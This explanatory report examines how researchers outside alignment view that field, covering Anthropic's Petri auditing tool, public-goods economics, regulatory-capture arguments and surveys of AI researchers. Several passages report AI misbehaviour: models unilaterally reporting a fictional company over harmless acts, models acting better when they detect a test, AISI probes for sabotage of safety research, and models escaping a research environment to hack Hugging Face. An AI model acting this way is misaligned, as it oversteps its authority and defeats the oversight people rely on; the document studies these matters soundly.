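# How technical communities outside alignment research see it, and what follows for hiring, open source and politics

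## Alignment research, its outside observers and the charge of capture

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent serious harm from AI, which also includes security, testing for dangerous abilities, and policy. Most people with the skill to build, study or attack AI systems work outside alignment research. They include academic machine-learning researchers, software developers, security researchers, and people who release open-source software or open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify). Some think alignment research benefits everyone. Others suspect that the largest AI companies use it, and the fears behind it, to shut out rivals. Many hold neither view. How common each view is, and whether these views affect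 who takes which job or which bills become law, are empirical questions.

### What alignment researchers do

*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines alignment research as trying to make AI systems dependably follow the goals people set for them and to keep them "within specified constraints". AISI also runs a grant fund, and its *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two problems. One is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them. The other is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

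One example is Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a plain-language description of a situation to test. One AI model, the auditor, plans the test and starts a conversation with the model being tested, the target. The auditor can play the user, invent software tools and fake their results, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for traits such as deception, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy) and cooperation with harmful requests.

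Anthropic's first trial ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. In one group of scenarios, the model being tested worked inside a fictional company and found signs of wrongdoing in its files. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic's researchers suggested that familiar story patterns drove this behaviour more than any consistent concern to minimise harm.

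Capable models often recognise tests of this kind and may behave better in them than in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that catches implausible messages from the auditor. Together, the changes cut signs of test awareness in Anthropic's own Claude models by a median of 47%. The researchers had worked from cases in which a model stated its suspicion, and they had no firm evidence about unstated awareness. In late 2025, AISI built its own, more realistic version of Petri to see whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research inside a simulated AI company. It found no sabotage but warned that the method could miss a sophisticated model that acts only when confident of success.

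Petri's short history shows several of the institutions that do this work. A frontier lab wrote the tool, a government institute adapted it, and a nonprofit took over its development in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Universities and other research groups take part largely through grants. AISI's fund, the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications in its first round and awarded £27 million to 60 projects (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). The government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, lists public agencies and philanthropies among the backers, along with Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, another frontier lab, joined later. Its vice president of research, Mia Glaese, said in the announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard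 AI development*, that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". A research group may therefore do independent alignment work partly on money from the companies whose models it studies. An outsider can see that arrangement as healthy or as compromising, and the grant list alone is not enough to decide between the two views.

### What the outside communities have at stake

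Academic machine-learning researchers need models they can inspect and modify, which the frontier labs' main products do not allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research". Academics also compete with alignment researchers for students and grants.

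Open-weight developers are more directly exposed to regulation. Once they release a model, they cannot revoke access to it or update its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites this as a danger, while supporters of open models consider it a strength. A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a model would effectively ban open-weight releases, whereas a company that runs its models on its own servers could comply through engineering work.

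Most software developers encounter alignment research as customers. They notice it when a safeguard blocks ordinary work, and they have an interest in keeping more than one supplier in business. The problem with safeguards is worse for security researchers, because finding a flaw in order to fix it looks much like finding one in order to exploit it, and a model that refuses to write attack code hinders defenders as well as attackers. These groups overlap, since the same person may maintain an open-source library, pay for Claude and hunt for vulnerabilities.

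### When alignment research is a public good

Economists use the term "public good" more narrowly than ordinary speakers, who mean anything that benefits the public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, a public good must meet two conditions. It must be non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, an idea the economist Paul Samuelson formalised in 1954. It must also be non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep others from using it. National defence meets both conditions and a grain of rice meets neither.

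A published alignment method fits the definition of a public good, and so does an open tool like Petri, since a thousand laboratories can use the same code. A training method that a company keeps secret does not fit, because the company can shut out others who could use it at no loss to the company. A safeguard sold with a product, such as a filter on a paid chatbot, does not fit either, because only customers get the service. Economists call goods that are non-rivalrous but excludable "club goods". The encyclopedia separates the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from any particular engine, which is not. Similarly, a published account of how to build the filter could be a public good while the filter itself remains part of a product. The filter may still protect bystanders, for instance by refusing to help a criminal, but many private goods have such spillovers.

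Even the clear cases have drawbacks. The code for Petri is free, but Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, *Inspect Petri*, warns that a full audit typically takes a few hours and non-trivial fees for model access. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing power and specialist staff are rivalrous and excludable. It adds that safety techniques are often entangled with techniques that make models more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep some of them private.

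The classification matters because markets tend to supply too few public goods. The encyclopedia's standard example also applies to AI safety. Suppose two AI companies each value a shared safety test at 100, and the test costs 150 to build. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building, and if they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, it loses 50 and the other gains 100 without paying. Each company is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so neither builds the test. Blomquist and colleagues expect this kind of free-riding to keep investment in AI safety below what society needs.

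Anthropic gave Petri away anyway. A company can have private reasons to do so, such as reputation or the help of outside contributors. Those reasons do not affect whether the tool is a public good, because the definition concerns access, not motives.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. The idea owes most to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms may want subsidies from the state, but they often prefer help keeping out new rivals, who would claim a share of any subsidy. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed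 a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Producers win such contests because a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little, an argument that ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson.

The theory is weaker than its most quoted line suggests. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article and offered evidence from only a few areas. Within about a decade of its publication, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which fits badly with a theory of regulation as a barrier to entry. Stigler also did not think that politics always favours the biggest firms. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners were allotted 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

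In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, used the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws out of moral conviction, and bootleggers support them because the closures remove legal competition. The law can pass without anyone lying or conspiring, and the Baptists give it a public justification that the bootleggers could not. Critics who apply this to AI cast safety advocates as the Baptists and frontier labs as the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because a frontier lab can employ sincere alignment researchers and also profit from the rule they recommend.

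David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily meet (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms whose revenue or spending on training falls below a threshold.

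To see why exemptions matter so much to this argument, suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $2 million a year in staff, testing and paperwork. The table gives this cost as a share of revenue, first with no exemption and then with one for firms whose revenue is under $100 million.

| Annual revenue | No exemption | Firms under $100 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
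| $100 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 million | 40% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the law could put the smallest firm out of business while barely affecting the largest. The exemption gives the small firm a slight advantage over the incumbent. The burden now falls hardest on the firm that has just crossed the exemption's threshold, which may give growing companies a reason to stay below it.

The first column has real counterparts. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), argues that safety rules can favour large firms even when they do good on balance. His examples are the US requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective, which established companies can afford more easily, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to exit. Kahn gives the contrasting example of restaurants, where chains probably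 find health and labour rules easier to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. These cases differ largely in how big the fixed cost is for the smallest competitor.

A revenue-based exemption also doesn't address burdens that don't depend on a developer's size. A duty to control every copy of a model would stop a large open-weight developer as surely as a small one, and it would hurt exempt firms that build products on the large developer's models.

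### What a benefit to incumbents can prove

If the law has no exemption and the $10 billion company supports it, that support is weak evidence about the company's motives. Both a company that feared an accident and one that only wanted fewer rivals would back the law.

Observers can easily go wrong when inferring capture, even from Stigler's own data. Stigler found that US states in the 1930s set looser weight limits for trucks where railway hauls were longer. He took this as a sign of railway influence, since trucks threatened railways mainly on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation, that thinly populated states have long railway hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. The same pattern could come from capture or from sensible safety policy, and a rule can serve an industry and the public at once.

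A company would give better evidence of sincerity by supporting rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals, or by taking expensive precautions that no law requires. Even proof of sincerity would not show that the danger is real, because a sincere company can be mistaken about a risk and a cynical one can be right. That depends on how AI systems behave, and the evidence about their behavior has changed. AISI's tests of late 2025 found no sabotage, but Kahn reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models.

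A person may distrust alignment research itself, doubting that a test measures what its makers intend or that others can repeat it. Or they may distrust the companies that pay for the research, the claims about risk, or the laws that those claims are meant to justify. Petri shows how someone can trust the research without trusting the company. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. A reader who distrusts Anthropic has good reason to be wary of that ranking, but can also download the tool and run it again. The 2026 version used judge models from three different companies. When Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, it said this was partly so that people across the industry would see the results as "neutral and credible". In giving that reason, Anthropic conceded that distrust of a company can spread to its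 research.

Views on each risk claim and each law also need to be separated. A security researcher might use Petri every week and accept that AI models can escape a test environment, yet doubt that they could cause human extinction and oppose a licensing law. Another might accept the extinction risk and still think a particular bill would do nothing about it. A survey that asks only whether people "support AI safety" would miss these differences.

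Distrust of alignment research could affect at least hiring, open source and politics, though each effect is a hypothesis to test. Engineers who see alignment as a sales tool for frontier labs may decline to work on it, or may do so only at a university or public institute, although pay and a shortage of openings could produce the same pattern. Open-source developers who suspect capture may withhold code and bug reports from lab-led projects. If so, moving a tool to a nonprofit should bring in more outside contributors. Technical opposition may also give legislators a reason to weaken or reject safety bills, but its effect is hard to separate from that of company lobbying on the same bills. In all three areas, the causation could be reversed, because a developer who expects to lose from a rule has a motive to doubt the research behind it. Evidence that distrust preceded a change in behaviour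 would therefore be much stronger than evidence that the two occur together.

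## A survey of 4,260 AI researchers on risk, industry and openness

The broadest evidence on what AI researchers think about these matters comes from a University College London (UCL) survey of people who had recently posted AI papers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyse 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, and believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They asked about risks, the technology industry's influence on research, and open-source models. They did not ask whether alignment research serves the public or the leading companies, so their results are only indirect evidence on that question.

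### Who answered

The team found researchers to survey through arXiv, a website where many computer scientists post papers before peer review. It collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These articles had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and did not pay participants. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024.

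The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3% of those invited) finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses (4.3%). The paper lists completion and consent as the conditions for keeping a response, but does not explain further why a fifth of the finished responses were excluded.

Of those who remained, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 71% had doctorates. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. The sample also included scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. That breadth makes the survey useful for learning what people outside alignment research think. It is a poorer guide to the views of frontier lab staff, since only 23% of respondents worked in industry or the public sector.

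According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% of the researchers surveyed saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 survey of the UK public, 28% saw more risks. But four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed.

### What worries them most

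The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. After automated sorting failed, the team coded the answers by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into provisional categories, which the group refined into a final scheme of 51 codes. Each answer could receive up to three codes.

Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The categories closest to the dispute over alignment and capture rank lower. The shares below are from O'Donovan and colleagues.

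| Code | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | Whether AI fits human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Power concentration | Control of AI by a few dominant actors | 3.9% |
| Profit-driven development | Commercial priorities placed above the public interest | 3.2% |
| Tech companies | The control and conduct of the largest firms | 2.1% |

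Between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers concerned alignment or existential risk, and between 3.9% and 9.2% concerned corporate power. These ranges overlap, so the data don't show that more researchers distrust the companies than fear AI itself. The figures are ranges because one answer could receive several codes. For example, a respondent who feared that a company racing for profit would lose control of its model could count under alignment, profit and tech companies. The upper bound is the sum of the codes in each group, two for dangerous AI and three for corporate power. The lower bound is the largest single code in the group, which would be the true figure if the smaller codes overlapped with it completely. Overlap must have been fairly common, because the frequencies of all the codes add up to about 137%.

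The grouping is also a matter of choice, and either group can be made to look larger by including more codes. Adding the codes for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment raises the upper bound for dangerous AI to 12.0%. Adding inequality and worries about the AI research ecosystem, such as universities losing the lead to companies, raises the upper bound for corporate power to 13.9%.

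Some distrust of companies also appears under other codes. The respondent whose answer the team printed to illustrate malicious use named "profit-hungry corporations" alongside criminals and armies, and dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence. The malicious-use code may also hide fear of catastrophe. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes coding most of the answers and notes that few people who worried about misuse named a particular use, so the same answer could have come from someone thinking of an engineered virus or of scam emails.

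Worrying about corporate power is different from alleging regulatory capture. One respondent complained that AI "centralizes power in the hands of a few corporate actors", and blamed dependence on their computing power, data, labour and software, without mentioning safety rules. An allegation of capture would add that alignment research, or the fear behind it, helps the companies gain that power. The code for hype (5.1%) may include people who believe this, but it covers any exaggerated claim about AI. The code for regulation (4.0%) combines people who want more regulation with people who want less.

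Researchers' views differed more clearly by what they expected of AI than by who employed them. Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the top worry for 2% and 10% respectively.

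By contrast, Karanam found that about the same share of academic and industry researchers named existential risk. If companies promoted fear of AI for their own ends, as critics suspect, one might expect their employees to express that fear more often than academics do. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), and more of them thought that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This is a weak test, because the industry category includes every kind of firm, and the handful of labs that critics have in mind may differ from the rest.

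### Industry's role and open models

Distrust of industry looked far more common when the UCL team asked respondents whether they agreed with a specific statement. A majority agreed that "the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, also lists concern about who sets research agendas among its main findings.

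Researchers who agree with that statement could hold opposite views of alignment research. An academic who thinks companies have too much say might want more public money for independent alignment work, such as grants from the UK's AI Security Institute. Another might see alignment as one of the priorities the companies have imposed.

Most respondents also agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. The team left the term undefined because its meaning is contested, so respondents may have had in mind the code, the trained parameters, the training data or all of them. An older survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, conducted in 2019 and reported by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this distinction matters a lot. In that survey, 84% thought that researchers must share a high-level description of their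 methods every time, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. For work with some chance of causing harm, 59% supported review before publication. "Must share every time" is a stricter standard than "should be open source", and the surveys are five years apart, so the difference does not show that researchers changed their minds. The older results are still a reason for caution before citing the UCL survey as support for releasing the parameters of every powerful model.

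Two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. This fits easily with the other commitments of a company that runs a model on its own servers, but it is awkward for an open-weight developer, who cannot recall a released model. If the same people responded to both statements, at least one in six must have endorsed both open models and developer responsibility. The survey results don't show how they would settle a conflict between the two.

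The respondents took positions on training data that would cost AI companies money. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission, as did 43% of researchers in industry, so working for a firm made little difference.

### The AI Impacts survey

Another survey is better known for its figures on extinction. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people who had published the previous year at one of five conferences or in one journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

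Respondents received one of three extinction questions at random. The most general, which 1,321 people answered, asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely disempowered for good. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the mean. A version restricted to the next 100 years also had a median of 5%.

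The remaining version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, the outcome alignment research is meant to prevent. Its median was 10%. The answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have raised the median by making the outcome easier to imagine.

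Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. In 2023, 70% of 1,329 respondents said more, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. This is probably the strongest sign of goodwill towards safety research in any of the surveys, but the question covered much more than alignment. It defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. The examples included making models easier to interpret, studying existential risk, proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. Researchers who wanted more interpretability work and those who wanted more policy work would therefore both have answered "more".

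The survey also asked about alignment. Respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would carry out people's requests to the letter, even where the result was not what they had wanted. More than half called this a very important problem (41%) or one of the most important in the field (13%), and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Many researchers outside the field may see alignment as a real and difficult problem that need not take priority yet, rather than as an urgent public good or a commercial weapon.

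In the same survey, 55% of 671 respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. A separate survey of 111 experts examined whether researchers who doubt alignment do not themselves know its basic concepts.

### Why "3% worry most" and "a median of 5%" can both be true

The UCL figure of 3.4% is the share of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry, whereas the AI Impacts figure of 5% is the median probability researchers gave for extinction. If 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about misinformation, which is already happening, the median probability would be 5% and the share naming extinction would be zero. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might still name extinction first because so much is at stake.

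The two teams got similar answers when they asked similar questions. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues rated 11 possible harms, and the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Misinformation also came top in the UCL team's list of negative effects, where 77% selected it. Wording a question differently can lead to a different headline about a similar group. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, summarised by Grace and colleagues, 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

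A sceptic could reply that nobody who really believed in a 5% chance of extinction would put misinformation first, since a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Perhaps respondents gave the 5% figure only because they were asked for a number. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment that lends this some support, in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. They acknowledge that the wording of questions might have a similar effect on their own respondents, though familiarity with statistics should limit it.

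People tend to worry about what is close, likely or within their power to change, and seldom rank their worries by expected deaths. The UCL result is good evidence that extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" instead of potential superintelligence, although half of their respondents thought AGI was inevitable.

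### The argument over method

The two teams have criticised each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they think it treats respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for anyone who would frame the risks differently. They also point out that the organisation behind the other team's survey focuses on existential risk.

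At least one participant came to a similar conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part. He complained that the questions gave no mechanism by which extinction would happen, and that talk of extinction serves as "a smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Like those who make the capture charge, he sees such talk as benefiting somebody by diverting attention, but his quoted remarks do not accuse any company of seeking rules against its rivals.

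Readers might also be suspicious of the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both long-time supporters of work on existential risk. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that such surveys have been easy to fund, which leaves little reason to please any one donor. Much of the money went to paying respondents, so that people without strong views would also take part.

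The survey paid $50, and its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when it asked about extinction. Grace's team also looked up public information on 589 people who had not responded and compared them with 369 who had. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but they gave the same median probability of extinction as academics. The most useful check is the median among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have joined out of alarm. That median was also 5%, compared with 9% among people who had thought about the subject a lot.

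AI Impacts in turn faults the UCL survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for its own survey, for excluding a fifth of completed surveys and for reporting no measure of non-response bias. The comparison of rates is a little unfair, because AI Impacts left failed email addresses out of its total and counted everyone who answered at least one question. Dividing finished surveys by all emails sent narrows the gap to about 13% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. Grace also called the choice of people to survey opaque. The 2026 paper lists the arXiv categories, the dates and the random draw, which largely answers that criticism.

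Self-selection can badly distort answers to this kind of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on people attending a talk on AI risk at Harvard, who answered a close variant of the AI Impacts question. Before the talk, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey. The paper gives several possible reasons for the difference, including the changed wording, the passage of time and the audience having chosen to attend. AI Impacts has some evidence that self-selection did not distort its survey. The UCL team assumes there was some self-selection in its own survey and cannot say in which direction it affected the results.

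AI Impacts' respondents are therefore more likely to resemble the people it set out to study, but UCL's open question is better for learning what researchers care about unprompted. The open question is also more informative about the reputation of alignment research, because a researcher's opinion of a field depends on more than the probability of the disaster it is meant to prevent.

### Other surveys, and the question nobody asked

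O'Donovan and colleagues review three further surveys that touch on regulation or the balance of risk and benefit. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% of the 475 members who responded preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The Pew Research Center found that the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed shared the public's wish for more regulation, despite being more optimistic about the technology. That is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief among experts that AI regulation as such is a trick by incumbents, though an expert can want more regulation and still think a particular bill was written for the largest firms. Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their pattern of answers. The largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

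These findings are getting old. The UCL fieldwork took place before reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and two years before OpenAI's models escaped a research environment and hacked Hugging Face. AI Impacts has since released a 2024 survey wave and summarises the results in its title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

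*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is a more recent but much smaller study, based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The concerns they raised most often were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Seventeen expected companies or governments increasingly to keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. The sample is too small and select to represent the profession, but the interviews suggest that the same person can fear both advanced AI and the companies building it. A survey that sorts people by one fear or the other may miss those who hold both.

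None of these surveys measured whether researchers think alignment research mainly serves the public or incumbents. Zhang and colleagues came closest in 2019, when they asked which institutions researchers trusted to shape AI in the public interest. Trust was high in international bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union, and low in the armed forces of the researchers' own countries. But trust in an institution is different from an opinion of the research it funds. To measure that opinion, a survey would need to describe a particular piece of work, such as a free testing tool or a published training method, and ask who gains from it. Half the respondents could be told that a frontier lab had funded the work and the other half that a university had, and their answers could then be compared. The survey would also need a wider sample, because the two large surveys excluded software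 developers who don't post papers or publish at AI conferences.

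## Does unfamiliarity explain doubt about alignment? A survey of 111 experts

More than half of the researchers AI Impacts asked in 2023 thought that concern about future AI comes largely from misunderstandings of AI research. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests instead that many AI experts doubt the danger because they don't know the alignment literature. If Field is right, explaining alignment research to sceptics should persuade some of them and help with hiring. It would help much less with sceptics who already know the arguments and reject them, or who distrust the people making them.

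### Who took part

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the project. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and about 9% were safety researchers, most of them from that fellowship.

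The safety group was very small. Field's percentages for each profession fit 86 people, not 111, probably because some respondents dropped out before that question. The safety researchers' average scores fit a group of seven. If one of the seven had answered one point higher or lower on a five-point scale, the group's average would have shifted by 0.14.

### What they believed

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had held with AI experts, and used Claude to extract common objections from the interviews. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, then the average score in each group.

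| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
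| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

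Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a researcher can think a disaster is worth guarding against and still think other people exaggerate its likelihood.

Far fewer people objected to safety work than doubted the size of the risk. Industry respondents rejected the statement that safety work wastes time slightly more firmly than safety researchers did, but both groups are too small for the difference to mean much. Field acknowledges that people who already cared about safety may have been more likely to reply. The statement did not mention who benefits from safety work, so someone who thought the work was useful mainly to the largest companies could also have rejected the statement. One respondent brought up companies unprompted,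 writing that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

### What they knew

Field also asked how well the experts knew four terms from the alignment literature and four from machine learning. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

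Almost everyone knew the basic machine-learning terms. The more specialised ones were empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data) and Markov random fields (models that represent dependence between variables as a network).

| Concept | Respondents who knew at least a little about it | Academics who did |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 67% | 70% |
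| Scalable oversight | 42% | 37% |
| Instrumental convergence | 37% | 30% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 23% | 20% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 57% | 74% |
| Markov random fields | 59% | 56% |

In Field's survey, 21% of the experts said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or a fair amount. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% "had heard of" it. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it, and more had if any of the remaining 63% had "only heard of" the term. The paper makes the same mistake with coherent extrapolated volition, which 8% knew well or fairly well.

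The corrected figures should be compared with respondents' knowledge of other technical terms. About four in ten did not know even a little about empirical risk minimisation, and a similar share did not know about Markov random fields, though Field took both terms from Stanford machine-learning courses. By comparison, two-thirds knew at least a little about the alignment problem. Researchers specialise, and many don't know the technical terms of a neighbouring subfield.

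Instrumental convergence is the standard argument for expecting advanced AI to resist being switched off. Only 37% of respondents knew even a little about the term, but 51% thought that self-preservation drives would emerge, so at least 14% accepted roughly the same idea without knowing its name. The three professional groups also gave similar answers about self-preservation, but differed much more on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. They seem to disagree less about whether AI would try to preserve itself than about whether anyone could stop it.

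### Tools, agents and the direction of cause

Field sorts the beliefs into two clusters. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that anyone can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner and know fewer alignment terms. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to have a drive for self-preservation, favour caution and know more alignment terms. These clusters are correlations between answers, and Field did not count how many people belonged to each. Many respondents may hold beliefs from both, like those who considered the risks overstated but still wanted researchers to be concerned about them.

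Field concludes that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature" than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) states this more firmly, citing Field as showing that experts disagree partly because their exposure to safety arguments differs. The evidence is weaker than that, because the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was -0.23. Differences in familiarity therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation), although Field's conclusion calls the relationship strong.

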